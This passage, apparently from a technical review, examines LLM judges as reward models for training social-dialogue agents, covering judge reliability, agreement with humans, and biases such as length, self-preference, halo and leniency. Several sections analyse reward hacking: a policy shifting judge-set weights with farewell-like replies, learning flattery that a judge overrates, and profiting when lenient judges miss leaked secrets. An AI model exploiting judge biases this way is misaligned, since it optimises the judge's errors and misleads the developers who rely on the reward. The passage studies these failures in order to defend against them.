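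Wang and colleagues conclude that adapting the weights during a conversation works better than any constant choice. But the hand-set weights also change with the stage, and they did no better on goals than the best constant weights. The advantage seems to come from letting the judge respond to each turn, not from the stages. The hand-set schedule may also have been poor, since it puts the most weight on goals and the least on relational attunement at the end, when their theory calls for balance. As with Yu and colleagues' weights, the tests repeated only the evaluation of each policy, not its training, so some of the 2.4-point lead could be luck.

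If the judge also sets the weights, the policy can influence its reward through the weights as well as the scores. The invented dealer from the earlier example passed 0.67 of the criteria for goal advancement and scored 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1 on the other dimensions, which gave a process reward of 0.78 with equal weights. Without changing any pass or fail or exceeding the cap, the judge could raise the reward to 1 by putting all the weight on strategy and coherence, or lower it to 0.5 by putting all the weight on relational attunement and persona.

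A policy could therefore learn to write replies that shift the weight towards whatever it does well. For instance, a reply that sounds like a farewell might lead the judge to treat the conversation as late-stage, when pushing for a better price matters less. The prompt partly prevents this by having the judge state its weights before it writes the criteria, so it can't adjust the weights to fit verdicts it has already written. But the judge has read the reply by then, and its impression of the reply may still influence the weights.

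The ablation suggests that this did little harm. A separate model judged whether the policy reached its goal, and by that measure the judge's weights were the best of the four. The policy may still have exploited the weights to some extent, or might do so in longer training.

Letting the judge do the whole calculation makes the problem harder to detect. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes an "implicit" method, in which the judge reads all the criteria, each labelled by importance, and returns a single score. This avoids tuning the weights by hand, but nobody can see what weights the judge used. SocialRL's weights are at least recorded, so researchers can check whether they drift towards the dimensions on which the policy scores highest.

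It would be better for the judge to set the weights from the dialogue so far, before it sees the new reply. The weights could still adapt to the conversation, but the policy couldn't change them with the reply being scored, and all candidate replies to the same history would be scored with the same weights. The policy could still influence the weights for later turns, though that would take more planning than adding a farewell.

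## Consistency of the judge and agreement with people

If the judge's original score is wrong, rescaling or weighting it won't correct the error. If the judge gives our buyer a 7 for paying 85 dollars, we can ask four separate questions about that score.

| Question | Usual statistic | What the statistic can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Would the same judge give a 7 again? | Test-retest reliability, the agreement between repeated runs | The judge may repeat the same mistake |
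| Would another judge give a 7? | Correlation between the two judges' scores | A constant offset, and any mistake both judges make |
| Would people give a 7? | Correlation with human scores, or kappa for labels such as pass and fail | A constant offset, and whether the disagreements follow a pattern |
| Would people agree with one another? | Kappa, or the correlation between raters | Whether they were careless or hold different views |

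The judge's agreement with people should be compared with how well people agree with each other. A correlation of 0.7 between the judge's scores and one person's is poor if two people's scores correlate at 0.9, but excellent if they correlate at 0.6.

Kappa corrects the raw rate of agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two raters give the same label, and $p_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. Suppose two raters each mark 90 percent of episodes as "kept the secret". They would agree 82 percent of the time even if they marked at random at that rate, so actual agreement of 91 percent gives a kappa of only 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also handles more than two raters and ordered scales.

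Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on general chatbot answers, using about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, where experts compared pairs of answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts 84.9 percent of the time but had a kappa of 0.511. Chance agreement, the paper's explanation for the gap, would account for only part of it if the three labels (first, second and tie) were equally common, because correcting for chance would then lower 0.849 only to 0.77. The rest probably comes from ties, because the match rate leaves out pairs that people called ties.

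Correlation does not show whether a judge's scores are consistently too high or too low. For example, scores of 5, 6 and 7 correlate perfectly with scores of 7, 8 and 9. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored 977 Portuguese exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each judge's scores had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with human scores, but the average scores of the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart.

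### What each kind of error does in training

Suppose a GRPO group contains several chair sales, and sale $i$ deserves a score of $q_i$. We can write the judge's score as

$$x_i = q_i + c + b_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $c$ is an offset shared by the whole group, $b_i$ is an error that depends on what the buyer did, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which leaves

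$$x_i - \bar{x} = (q_i - \bar{q}) + (b_i - \bar{b}) + (\varepsilon_i - \bar{\varepsilon})$$

The shared offset cancels out, even if the judge is harsh in one scenario and lenient in another. The offset still matters when a method compares a score with a fixed number. For example, if the cut-off for training examples is 7, sales that deserve a 5 will pass when the judge scores two points too high.

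Random noise pushes the policy in no particular direction, so it averages out over many groups. However, it multiplies the number of samples training needs by roughly $1 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_q^2$, where $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\sigma_q$ is that of the deserved scores within a group. If $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is 0.5, training needs about 6 percent more samples when $\sigma_q$ is 2 and twice as many when $\sigma_q$ is 0.5. The same noise therefore requires more samples if the policy's replies grow more alike during training.

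An error that depends on behaviour doesn't average out. Suppose four buyers all pay 85 dollars and deserve a 7, but the judge adds a point whenever a buyer compliments the seller's taste. Two of them do, so the scores are 8, 8, 7 and 7. The mean is 7.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the flatterers get an advantage of +1 and the others -1. The policy learns to flatter, although flattery achieved nothing, and more data makes it learn this more reliably. It maximises $q + b$, the deserved score plus the judge's error.

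Some judges also spread their scores over a narrower or wider range than people do. Sunkavalli found that on two of four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones, relative to human raters. The effect was absent on the third set and reversed on the fourth. With a single reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation corrects for a uniformly narrowed range. If the method adds several dimensions together before dividing, a dimension with a narrowed range has less influence on the total. On an integer scale, a narrower range also produces more ties.

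### Repeating the same score

Most measurements of repeated scoring use material other than social episodes. Norman and colleagues ran 16 of their judges three to five times on the same items at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model pick its most probable next word. Test-retest reliability averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found much less stability. Over three runs on MT-Bench, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3 percent of cases. Temperature may explain part of the difference. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95 percent of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70 percent at temperature 1. Sunkavalli,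 who used a temperature of 0.7, attributed 38 to 100 percent of the variation between readings to that setting, depending on the judge.

Consistency also depends on the quality being scored. On summaries, Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges were often consistent about coherence but very inconsistent about fluency, possibly because nearly all modern summaries are fluent. Alpha compares disagreement with the spread of scores, so even small disagreements produce a low alpha when the scores hardly vary. Believability in SOTOPIA, where almost everything gets a 9, would probably have a similarly low alpha.

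Lowering the temperature makes a judge more repeatable but not more accurate. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) measured how far DeepSeek-V3.2's marks were from the correct ones at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The error hardly changed, ranging from 0.185 to 0.197 when the model marked without a reference solution. The paper also notes that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output from a hosted model, because the provider processes requests in batches and may route them through different parts of the network.

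Setting the judge's temperature to 0 mostly makes its noise repeatable instead of removing it. If a sale lies on the border between a 6 and a 7, the judge may give it a 6 every time it reads that exact transcript, but a 7 if someone adds a space. Rerunning the same transcript would suggest perfect consistency, so the trivial edits in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* are a better test. Repeatable noise affects training much as ordinary noise does, because the policy rarely produces the same conversation twice.

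A repeatable score isn't necessarily a good one. A judge that gave every buyer a 7 would be perfectly repeatable, but its scores would be useless for telling better buyers from worse ones. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in Norman and colleagues' tests, at 0.992, but it also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer because of its position. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that reliability and validity, as it defines them, do not bound each other. It also warns that a policy may exploit any difference the judge can't detect.

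### Integer scores, pass-or-fail criteria and comparisons

Wang and colleagues claim that pass-or-fail criteria are more stable than ratings. The evidence on this claim comes from separate studies that use different statistics, so it allows only a rough comparison.

Pass-or-fail verdicts seem very stable. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) had several models mark conversations against pass-or-fail criteria, using a prompt developed by Khan Academy, an education non-profit. Repeated calls at temperature 1 agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.886 to 0.969. But single calls agreed with human markers at only 0.56 to 0.75, so the models often repeated verdicts that the human markers disagreed with.

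Numerical scores can also be fairly stable. Nine of Sunkavalli's 12 judges reached a dependability of 0.8 (on a scale from 0 to 1 of how reproducible a score is) with a single reading, and the other three needed two. But each essay's total was the sum of five sub-scores, and adding them cancels some of the noise. A single SOTOPIA score from 0 to 10 doesn't have that benefit.

Judges' comparisons between two answers look least stable when the choice is difficult. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), an instability score for verdicts on the same pair rose from about 0.13 on easy items to 0.38 on hard ones for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from about 0.16 to 0.41 for a 30-billion-parameter version. Changing the temperature made almost no difference. For the median judge in Norman and colleagues' tests, swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict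 in 9 percent of MT-Bench pairs and 17 percent of JudgeBench pairs.

A GRPO group is likely to contain many difficult pairs, since all its members are replies by the same policy to the same history. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of compute. Yu and colleagues' 16 replies form 120 pairs, or 240 comparisons if the judge reads each pair in both orders. However, comparisons don't need a common scale, so they avoid the problem of scores drifting harsher or more lenient.

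Pass-or-fail criteria make scores more stable but less detailed. Three criteria can produce only four different scores, and two replies that pass the same criteria score the same. Such criteria suit questions with observable answers, such as whether the price was 85 dollars or less. They are less helpful for judging how warmly the buyer and seller parted, because a "pass" hides most of the variation.

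### Agreement between judges

Yu and colleagues had five models score goal completion for three of their policies on SOTOPIA-hard. The last column shows the combined-reward policy's gain over behaviour cloning.

| Judge | Behaviour cloning | Goal reward | Goal, knowledge and relationship | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.81 | 1.05 |
| GPT-4 | 6.76 | 7.35 | 8.25 | 1.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.06 | 6.49 | 7.35 | 1.29 |
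| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.83 | 7.05 | 7.75 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.19 | 7.49 | 8.05 | 0.86 |

All five judges rank the policies in the same order, but their scores for a given policy differ a good deal. Claude gives the behaviour-cloned policy 6.06 and Qwen gives it 7.19, a gap larger than the entire gain from training as measured by GPT-4o. Goal scores from papers that used different judges therefore can't be compared.

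The shared ranking is better evidence that the judges are reliable for leaderboards than for training. Every figure in the table averages about 140 conversations, which cancels most of the noise. Two judges can agree on such averages and still disagree about which of four replies is best. Even averages can be too noisy to separate models on a leaderboard. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini to score 200 answers per task ten times each, and the remaining uncertainty in the averages was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models.

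### Agreement with people on social episodes

The first evidence for SOTOPIA-EVAL is from 2023 and concerns GPT-4, so it is mostly of historical interest, but it is still the most detailed by dimension. Zhou and colleagues sampled 200 episodes and had each character rated by several crowd workers who had passed a qualification test. They then correlated GPT-4's scores with the workers' averages, separately for characters played by models and by people.

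| Dimension | Models playing | People playing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secret | 0.22 | not given |

The judge did best on goal completion, where the transcript often contains a fairly plain answer. When people played, four of the six available correlations were lower, and the correlation for knowledge was not statistically significant. People's turns averaged 16.8 words, compared with 45.5 for GPT-4, so the judge may have had less evidence to use.

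A low correlation on secrets partly reflects how rarely anyone leaks one. If nearly every episode scores 0, a few disputed cases determine the correlation. GPT-4 gave the human players an average of exactly 0 on secrets in the hard scenarios. A correlation is undefined when one set of scores never varies, which may be why none is reported for the human players.

The workers agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.503. Zhou and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters choosing at random would use every label equally often. If each of the 11 points on a scale counted as a separate label, 0.503 would mean identical ratings about 55 percent of the time. Randolph's kappa also counts easy agreement in full, such as when two raters both give a 0 for secrets in an episode where nobody mentions one. Agreement on the harder dimensions may therefore have been lower than the overall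 figure.

When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it tended to score higher than they did, and on secrets and social rules it often scored higher than every human rater. This is dangerous in training because if the judge misses a leak that people would notice, the buyer who leaked gets a higher score than it deserves, while the discreet buyer doesn't. The error depends on behaviour, so it won't cancel when the two buyers' scores are compared.

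Yu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of single utterances with those of four human annotators on 20 episodes. Correlations between annotators ranged from 0.72 to 0.93 and averaged 0.82. GPT-4o's correlations with the annotators ranged from 0.64 to 0.77 and averaged 0.71, slightly below the 0.76 average for the annotator who agreed least with the others.

Part of GPT-4o's shortfall comes from noise in each person's ratings. If we assume that the annotators are equally reliable and their noise is independent, we can estimate the correlation with the average of very many people by dividing by the square root of 0.82. This gives about 0.78 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for a single person. The gap may be wider on new material, because Yu and colleagues had refined the judge's prompt using human annotations. Twenty episodes are also a small sample, since the utterances within an episode are not independent.

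Yu and colleagues collected human goal ratings for whole episodes, with two annotators rating each of 28 conversations per policy. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.67 to 0.87, depending on the policy, but were 1.4 to 1.9 points higher. The gap was widest for the policy trained on the combined reward.

Wang and colleagues report the strongest agreement. They checked SocialRL's judge on 100 dialogues and found a correlation of 0.816 with people's ratings for 497 single turns. For whole dialogues, the correlation was 0.930 on goal achievement and 0.946 on relationship change. The goal score is all-or-nothing and requires a quote as proof, so the judgement is almost factual. If the human verdicts were also yes or no and about half the dialogues succeeded, 0.930 would mean the same verdict on 96 or 97 dialogues out of 100. Combining several people's ratings also raises the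 correlation by removing some of their noise.

Even so, a high correlation over many dialogues can overstate how useful the judge is for training. Some scenarios are much easier than others, so a judge gets a high correlation just by identifying which conversations went well overall. But GRPO compares only samples from the same starting point. Suppose deserved scores have a variance of 4 between scenarios and 0.5 between attempts at the same scenario, and the judge's noise has a variance of 0.5. The correlation over all episodes is $\sqrt{4.5/5}$, or 0.95, but within a scenario it is only $\sqrt{0.5/1}$, or 0.71.

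A better test would be to show people several replies to the same history, ask them to rank the replies, and compare their rankings with the judge's. This would need little more human effort than the existing checks, and it would measure what the training update depends on.

### Where judges and people part

LLM judges and people agree much less about how good a conversation is than about whether a character reached its goal. In *Simple Agents, Biased Judges*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues (2026) generated open-ended conversations between several characters and had people and LLM judges compare them in pairs for naturalness, engagingness and overall quality. Across 319 comparisons, the kappa between people and judges was about 0.11, close to chance, while the kappa between people was 0.29, still low but clearly better. The judges were recent models. In a related paper, *Style over Substance*,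 Samanta and colleagues name GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash among them and report a kappa of about 0.11 to 0.17.

One cause is that the judges almost never called a tie. We can work out how much this could explain. Suppose people call a share $t$ of the pairs ties and split the rest evenly, and a judge never calls a tie but otherwise always agrees with them. If the judge chooses each side equally often, its kappa is

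$$\kappa = \frac{1-t}{1+t}$$

If people called 40 percent of pairs ties, a judge that never called ties but otherwise agreed with them perfectly would still reach a kappa of 0.43. Refusing ties could fully explain a kappa of 0.11 only if people called 80 percent of pairs ties, so the judges probably also disagreed with people about which conversation was better.

Two further experiments support this. Samanta and colleagues put a single agent with the style of a commercial assistant into a conversation, and the judges consistently preferred the resulting conversation. The judges also kept preferring conversations in the style of GPT models when the utterances were shuffled. This second result is a concern for turn-level rewards, because to credit the buyer's argument correctly, a judge has to notice whether it came before or after the seller's concession. A judge may pay more attention to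 order when the instructions ask about a particular goal, but that needs testing before anyone relies on its attributions.

### Agreement with the results of games

Games offer a check on the judge that doesn't depend on human opinion. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) ran a tournament of 4,588 episodes in which ten models played 22 social games, from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Werewolves. The rules decided who won, and Qwen3.8-27B scored every player on the seven SOTOPIA-EVAL dimensions.

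In the 18 competitive games, He and colleagues compared 15,501 pairs of players who had different results in the same episode. The player with the better result also had the higher average score in 92.5 percent of pairs, counting tied scores as half, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. However, the judge could read the results in the transcript, so this mainly shows that it can identify the winner and score that player higher.

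Leaving out goal completion reduces the agreement to 81.0 percent, which is still high for dimensions that aren't supposed to measure winning. Perhaps good players really are more believable and learn more. But the judge may have scored winners higher on everything because it knew they had won. Scoring the same transcripts with the endings removed would help separate these explanations.

When averaged for each model, the scores followed the tournament ranking even more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98, or 0.95 without goal completion. In the hidden-role games, models' average secret scores correlated at 0.67 with FANToM, a test of tracking what each person in a conversation knows, and at 0.77 with PrivacyLens, a privacy test, but only at about 0.1 with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Measures of secret-keeping computed from the rules of two games showed a similar pattern.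 Ten models are a small sample, but the secret score seems to measure something specific when averaged over enough episodes, even if the score for a single episode is unreliable.

### Averaging repeated scores and several judges

Averaging several scores of the same transcript reduces only the noise that changes between readings. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* found the individual calls too consistent for averaging to help much. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that recur in every reading. Even with three readings per essay, the scores from Sunkavalli's best judge were further from a trained human rater's than a second trained rater's were on three of the four English essay sets.

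Using several different judges is more promising. Sunkavalli's study of Portuguese essays allows a rough calculation because it separates two kinds of disagreement. On the 1,000-point scale, the variance is 3,471 for a judge's lasting disagreement with the other judges about a particular essay and 1,877 for differences between readings by the same judge. The table leaves out a judge's general harshness because it would cancel within a GRPO group.

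| Scores averaged | Lasting disagreement | Variation between readings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading by one judge | 3,471 | 1,877 | 5,348 |
| Four readings by one judge | 3,471 | 469 | 3,940 |
| One reading by each of four judges | 868 | 469 | 1,337 |

For the same number of calls, repeating one judge removes 26 percent of this error and using four judges removes 75 percent.

The second figure is optimistic, because it covers only errors on which the judges differ. If all 12 judges overrate long essays, the calculation treats the extra points as real quality. When the errors of $m$ judges each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

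$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

If the judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging four judges removes 37.5 percent of the error variance, and no number of judges can remove more than half. Samanta and colleagues' results suggest that current judges share some preferences, so a panel of similar models could agree strongly on the wrong reply.

Averaging a single judge's scores on several dimensions has the same limitation. When Sunkavalli's judges scored all five aspects of an essay in one call, their errors were correlated across aspects. Asking about each aspect in a separate call roughly halved the typical correlation, from 0.31 to 0.16, across six cheaper judges. Separate calls for goal, relationship and knowledge might have the same effect in SOTOPIA, but would triple the number of calls.

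Each judge on a panel should also score every sample in a group. Splitting the samples among the judges to save money brings back the offsets between judges that GRPO would otherwise cancel. In Sunkavalli's data, the judges' average scores had a standard deviation of 64 points, nearly as large as the 73 points of error in a single reading. If the samples were split, a buyer's advantage would depend largely on whether a harsh or a lenient judge scored its conversation.

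## Systematic biases in judging social behaviour

Averaging several judges' scores doesn't remove a preference they all share, and a policy can learn to satisfy it. Researchers know a fair amount about what judges favour in chatbot answers and essays, but much less about what they favour in conversations between agents. The table shows which biases have some evidence from social conversations and which we can only infer from other tasks.

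| Bias | The judge's error | Evidence from social conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Length and polish | Rewards extra words, confidence or detail that add nothing | Inferred from chatbot answers and essays |
| Own model family | Rewards text that resembles its own | Weak and mixed, from GPT-4 judging itself in SOTOPIA |
| Halo effect | Lets one quality affect the scores for others | Indirect, from game results |
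| Leniency | Overlooks or excuses violations | Direct, from GPT-4 and human raters in SOTOPIA |
| Agreeable talk | Prefers the manner of a helpful assistant | Direct, from comparisons of simulated group conversations |
| Order | Favours the character that comes first | Inferred from pairs of chatbot answers |
| Knowledge of the outcome | Rates early turns by how the conversation ended | Inferred from other kinds of judgement |

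### Length and polish

A judge has a length bias if it scores a reply higher for extra words that add nothing. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, measured this and 11 other biases with the benchmark JudgeBiasBench. They started with pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared. For the length test, a model shortened the better answer and padded the worse one, changing as little else as possible. The *bias sensitivity rate* is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. For length, it was 11.2 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1, 30.5 percent for o4-mini and 41.2 percent for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

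These rates overstate the bias, because an inconsistent judge will change some verdicts after any edit. Across all 12 biases, Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but also 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy on 4,504 pairs fell by only about 2 percentage points, compared with about 10 for Qwen3-8B. Norman and colleagues found hardly any length bias in their 21 judges. Their measure of length bias was below 0.011 for every judge, while two judges had a position bias above 0.10. Perhaps recent judges don't reward length much in general but can still be misled by padding in a weak answer.

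A padding test also needs a control for noise. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), Dev, Sloan and colleagues had four judges rescore student essays that a model had lengthened or shortened, with ten essays per test. On average, the judges gave the expected score to 42.5 percent of the lengthened essays and 47.5 percent of the shortened ones. But they gave it to only 37.5 percent of exact copies, so these errors aren't evidence of length bias.

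Length bias would do most harm when a social reward scores single turns, because GRPO then compares a padded reply directly with a concise one. A bias towards polish would favour a confident tone and specific details more than formatting. For example, our buyer's claim that a rival dealer has the same chair for 70 dollars is more specific than an honest remark about looking elsewhere. When Zhou, Huang and colleagues added specific details to the worse answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 changed fewer than 2 percent of their correct verdicts, while the study's seven reward models changed between 7.8 and 38.2 percent. A reward model that receives a judge's scores may therefore be vulnerable to added details even if the judge is not.

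One countermeasure is to train the judge on pairs in which the worse answer has the feature that the judge tends to favour. Zhou, Huang and colleagues report that this reduced the biases and largely preserved accuracy. Fitting a judge to ordinary human preferences is less promising, because people respond to surface features too. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, predictors that saw only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench.

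We could also measure the effect of padding and subtract it:

$$x' = x - \beta(\ell - \bar{\ell})$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the reply, $\bar{\ell}$ is the group's average length, and $\beta$ is the number of points each word of padding adds. If padding replies from 20 words to 45 raises their scores by 0.5, $\beta$ is 0.02, and a reply 30 words longer than average loses 0.6 points. $\beta$ has to be estimated from padded copies because longer ordinary replies may deserve their higher scores, for instance because they contain both an argument and an offer.

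### Preference for the judge's own model family

A judge shows self-preference when it scores text from its own model family above equally good text from other sources. This is an obvious worry about the original SOTOPIA results, because GPT-4 ranked first among the four models and was also the judge. However, Zhou and colleagues report that human raters' scores showed a similar trend, so self-preference can't explain the whole ranking.

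Their experiment with human players is a better check. In 40 conversations on hard scenarios, GPT-4 played against people, whose turns were much shorter than its own. Self-preference and length bias should both have helped GPT-4, yet as judge it gave the people 5.95 for goal completion and itself 4.85. On believability it gave itself 9.25 and the people 9.15. That gap is too small to mean much, but it is odd that the judge rated real people no more believable than a model. Self-preference can probably affect believability scores more, because they don't depend on a concrete outcome such as a price or an agreement.

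Testing for self-preference properly requires two judges and two players from families A and B. If $S_{jp}$ is judge $j$'s average score for player $p$, the combined self-preference of the two judges is

$$P = (S_{AA} - S_{AB}) - (S_{BA} - S_{BB})$$

Suppose a GPT judge gives a GPT buyer 7.6 and a Claude buyer 7.0, while a Claude judge gives them 6.9 and 7.1. Then $P$ is (7.6 − 7.0) + (7.1 − 6.9), or 0.8. Each subtraction removes the judge's overall harshness, and adding the two results cancels any real difference in skill between the buyers. Because $P$ measures only the judges' combined bias, human ratings are needed to work out how much of the 0.8 comes from each judge.

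In GRPO, all the samples in a group come from the same policy, so a fixed bonus for the policy's family would cancel. But some samples resemble the judge more than others, so a bonus for resemblance would remain, and training would pull the policy towards the judge's style, whatever family the policy came from.

Labels can bias judges independently of style. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached invented sources to texts and found that judges favoured texts labelled as human over those labelled as LLM-written. On a set of creative writing, swapping the two labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percent and Gemini's by 22 percent. The judges' explanations cited clarity, fluency or completeness, so reading them won't reveal this bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) therefore tests judges without labels before adding any. In a simulation, the simplest precaution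 is to remove model names from the transcript.

Another precaution is to use a judge from a different family. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn dialogue, requires the model under test, the simulated user and the judge to come from three different families, and repeats the scoring with a replacement judge. This removes self-preference in the strict sense, but not preferences that several families share. Samanta and colleagues' judges included a Gemini model and still preferred conversations in the style of GPT models. However, in *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them, so a panel from one family provides fewer independent opinions than its size suggests.

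### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when a rater's impression of one quality affects the scores for others. A judge might rate a buyer as more believable and better informed just because the buyer got a bargain. Suppose the total is a plain sum of seven scores, and each extra point of goal completion raises each of the other six by 0.2. An extra point of goal completion then adds 2.2 points to the total, even though its official weight is 1.

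Halo also reduces how much information the scores contain. Correlated errors limit the benefit of averaging scores just as they do for a panel of judges, so $k$ scores whose errors have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$ are worth only this many independent ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If SOTOPIA's seven scores were as correlated as those in Sunkavalli's essay study, they would be equivalent to about 2.4 independent scores when produced in a single call (correlation 0.31) and 3.6 when produced in separate calls (correlation 0.16).

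Human raters also show halo, perhaps more than LLM judges do. When Sunkavalli compared judges and two trained human raters on the same two sets of essays, no judge showed more halo than the human rater who showed more of it. An earlier comparison across different essay sets had suggested that judges show more halo than people, and the human raters' figures changed a great deal with the method of calculation. Halo figures from different studies are therefore hardly comparable.

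Scores on different dimensions can correlate without a halo effect, because the qualities themselves may go together. A pleasant buyer, for example, may really get a better price. The higher scores of game winners on the other six dimensions are therefore only indirect evidence of a halo effect.

An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing the behaviour on only one dimension and checking which scores change. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, did this for short texts such as summaries. They made 18 kinds of edit to 1,000 texts and asked human annotators which of 11 qualities each edit should affect. The table shows some of the GPT-3.5 results, which are old but illustrate what the test can find.

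| Edit | Quality it should lower | Fall in that score | Fall in an unrelated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Grammaticality | 3.65 | 0.61 (informativeness) |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | Non-contradiction | 3.68 | 2.78 (grammaticality) |
| A deleted sentence | Informativeness | 0.11 | 0.05 (fluency) |

The conflicting fact produced a strong halo effect, lowering the grammar score three-quarters as much as the score it was meant to lower. The deleted sentence left the unrelated score almost unchanged, but only because the judge barely detected the deletion. GPT-4 detected the intended changes better but also changed unrelated scores more.

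For SOTOPIA, suppose the buyer's profile again marks the loss of its job as a secret. In the original transcript it says, "I've got the week off, so I can think it over." In the edited one it says, "I've just lost my job, so I can think it over." The length, the price and the seller's replies stay the same. The buyer's secret score should fall, and its other six scores should not move. With similar edits for every dimension, the average effect on dimension $i$ of an edit aimed at dimension $j$ is

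$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[x_i\big(\text{edit}_j(\tau_n)\big) - x_i(\tau_n)\right]$$

where $\tau_n$ is the $n$-th transcript and $x_i$ is the judge's score on dimension $i$. A judge without halo has large effects where $i = j$ and effects near zero everywhere else. If each score has a noise variance of 0.6, the upper end of the range from the trivial edits described earlier, 100 transcripts give every entry a standard error of about 0.11. Scoring the originals and seven edited versions of each would take 800 calls.

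People need to check the edits, because some changes properly affect several dimensions. If the seller responded warmly to the news about the job, a higher relationship score would be correct. Whether a judge responds to relevant edits matters as much as whether it ignores irrelevant ones, because a judge that misses most changes can look free of the halo effect. The seven judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* scored 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant edits but only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones.

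Halo may arise partly because, when a judge writes all its scores in one reply, the earlier scores are in its context as it generates the later ones. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that a previous score left in the prompt influences the next one, and that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect. Hu, Gao and colleagues found that telling the judge to consider the given criterion alone brought only slight, unstable improvements.

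Scoring each dimension in a separate call is the best-supported countermeasure, and it halved the correlation in Sunkavalli's test. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also judges one criterion at a time by default for this reason. If seven calls per character are too expensive, shuffling the order of the dimensions at least stops the same score from always influencing the same neighbour. Neither method makes a score valid, and even the strongest judge in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, had correlations with human judgements of only 0.34 for the intentionality of dialogue replies and 0.35 for their style.

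### Leniency and agreeable talk

A lenient judge scores behaviour higher than it deserves. GRPO cancels this leniency if it raises every sample's score by the same amount. In SOTOPIA, GPT-4 often scored above every human rater on secrets and social rules, but a uniform increase is not possible on these dimensions. Both scales have a maximum of 0, and most episodes already score 0, so a judge can be lenient there only by overlooking or excusing violations.

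The discreet buyer from earlier scored 6 for goal completion and 0 for secret, while the leaky buyer scored 9 and -4. If the reward is the sum of the two scores, the discreet buyer gets 6 and the leaky buyer gets 5. A lenient judge that deducts only one point for the leak would raise the leaky buyer's reward to 8, above the discreet buyer's 6.

More recent judges also miss violations in long transcripts. Dev and colleagues edited 16 transcripts of agents carrying out tasks so that each one broke the scoring criteria. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of the violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. Gemini also wrongly marked 4 of 16 transcripts that met the criteria as violations. Combining the best three judges was no more accurate than using the best single judge.

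Prompt wording can make a judge much stricter. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark 600 answers as correct or incorrect. Detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, but accuracy rarely changed. A stricter judge may therefore miss fewer leaks only by accusing more innocent buyers.

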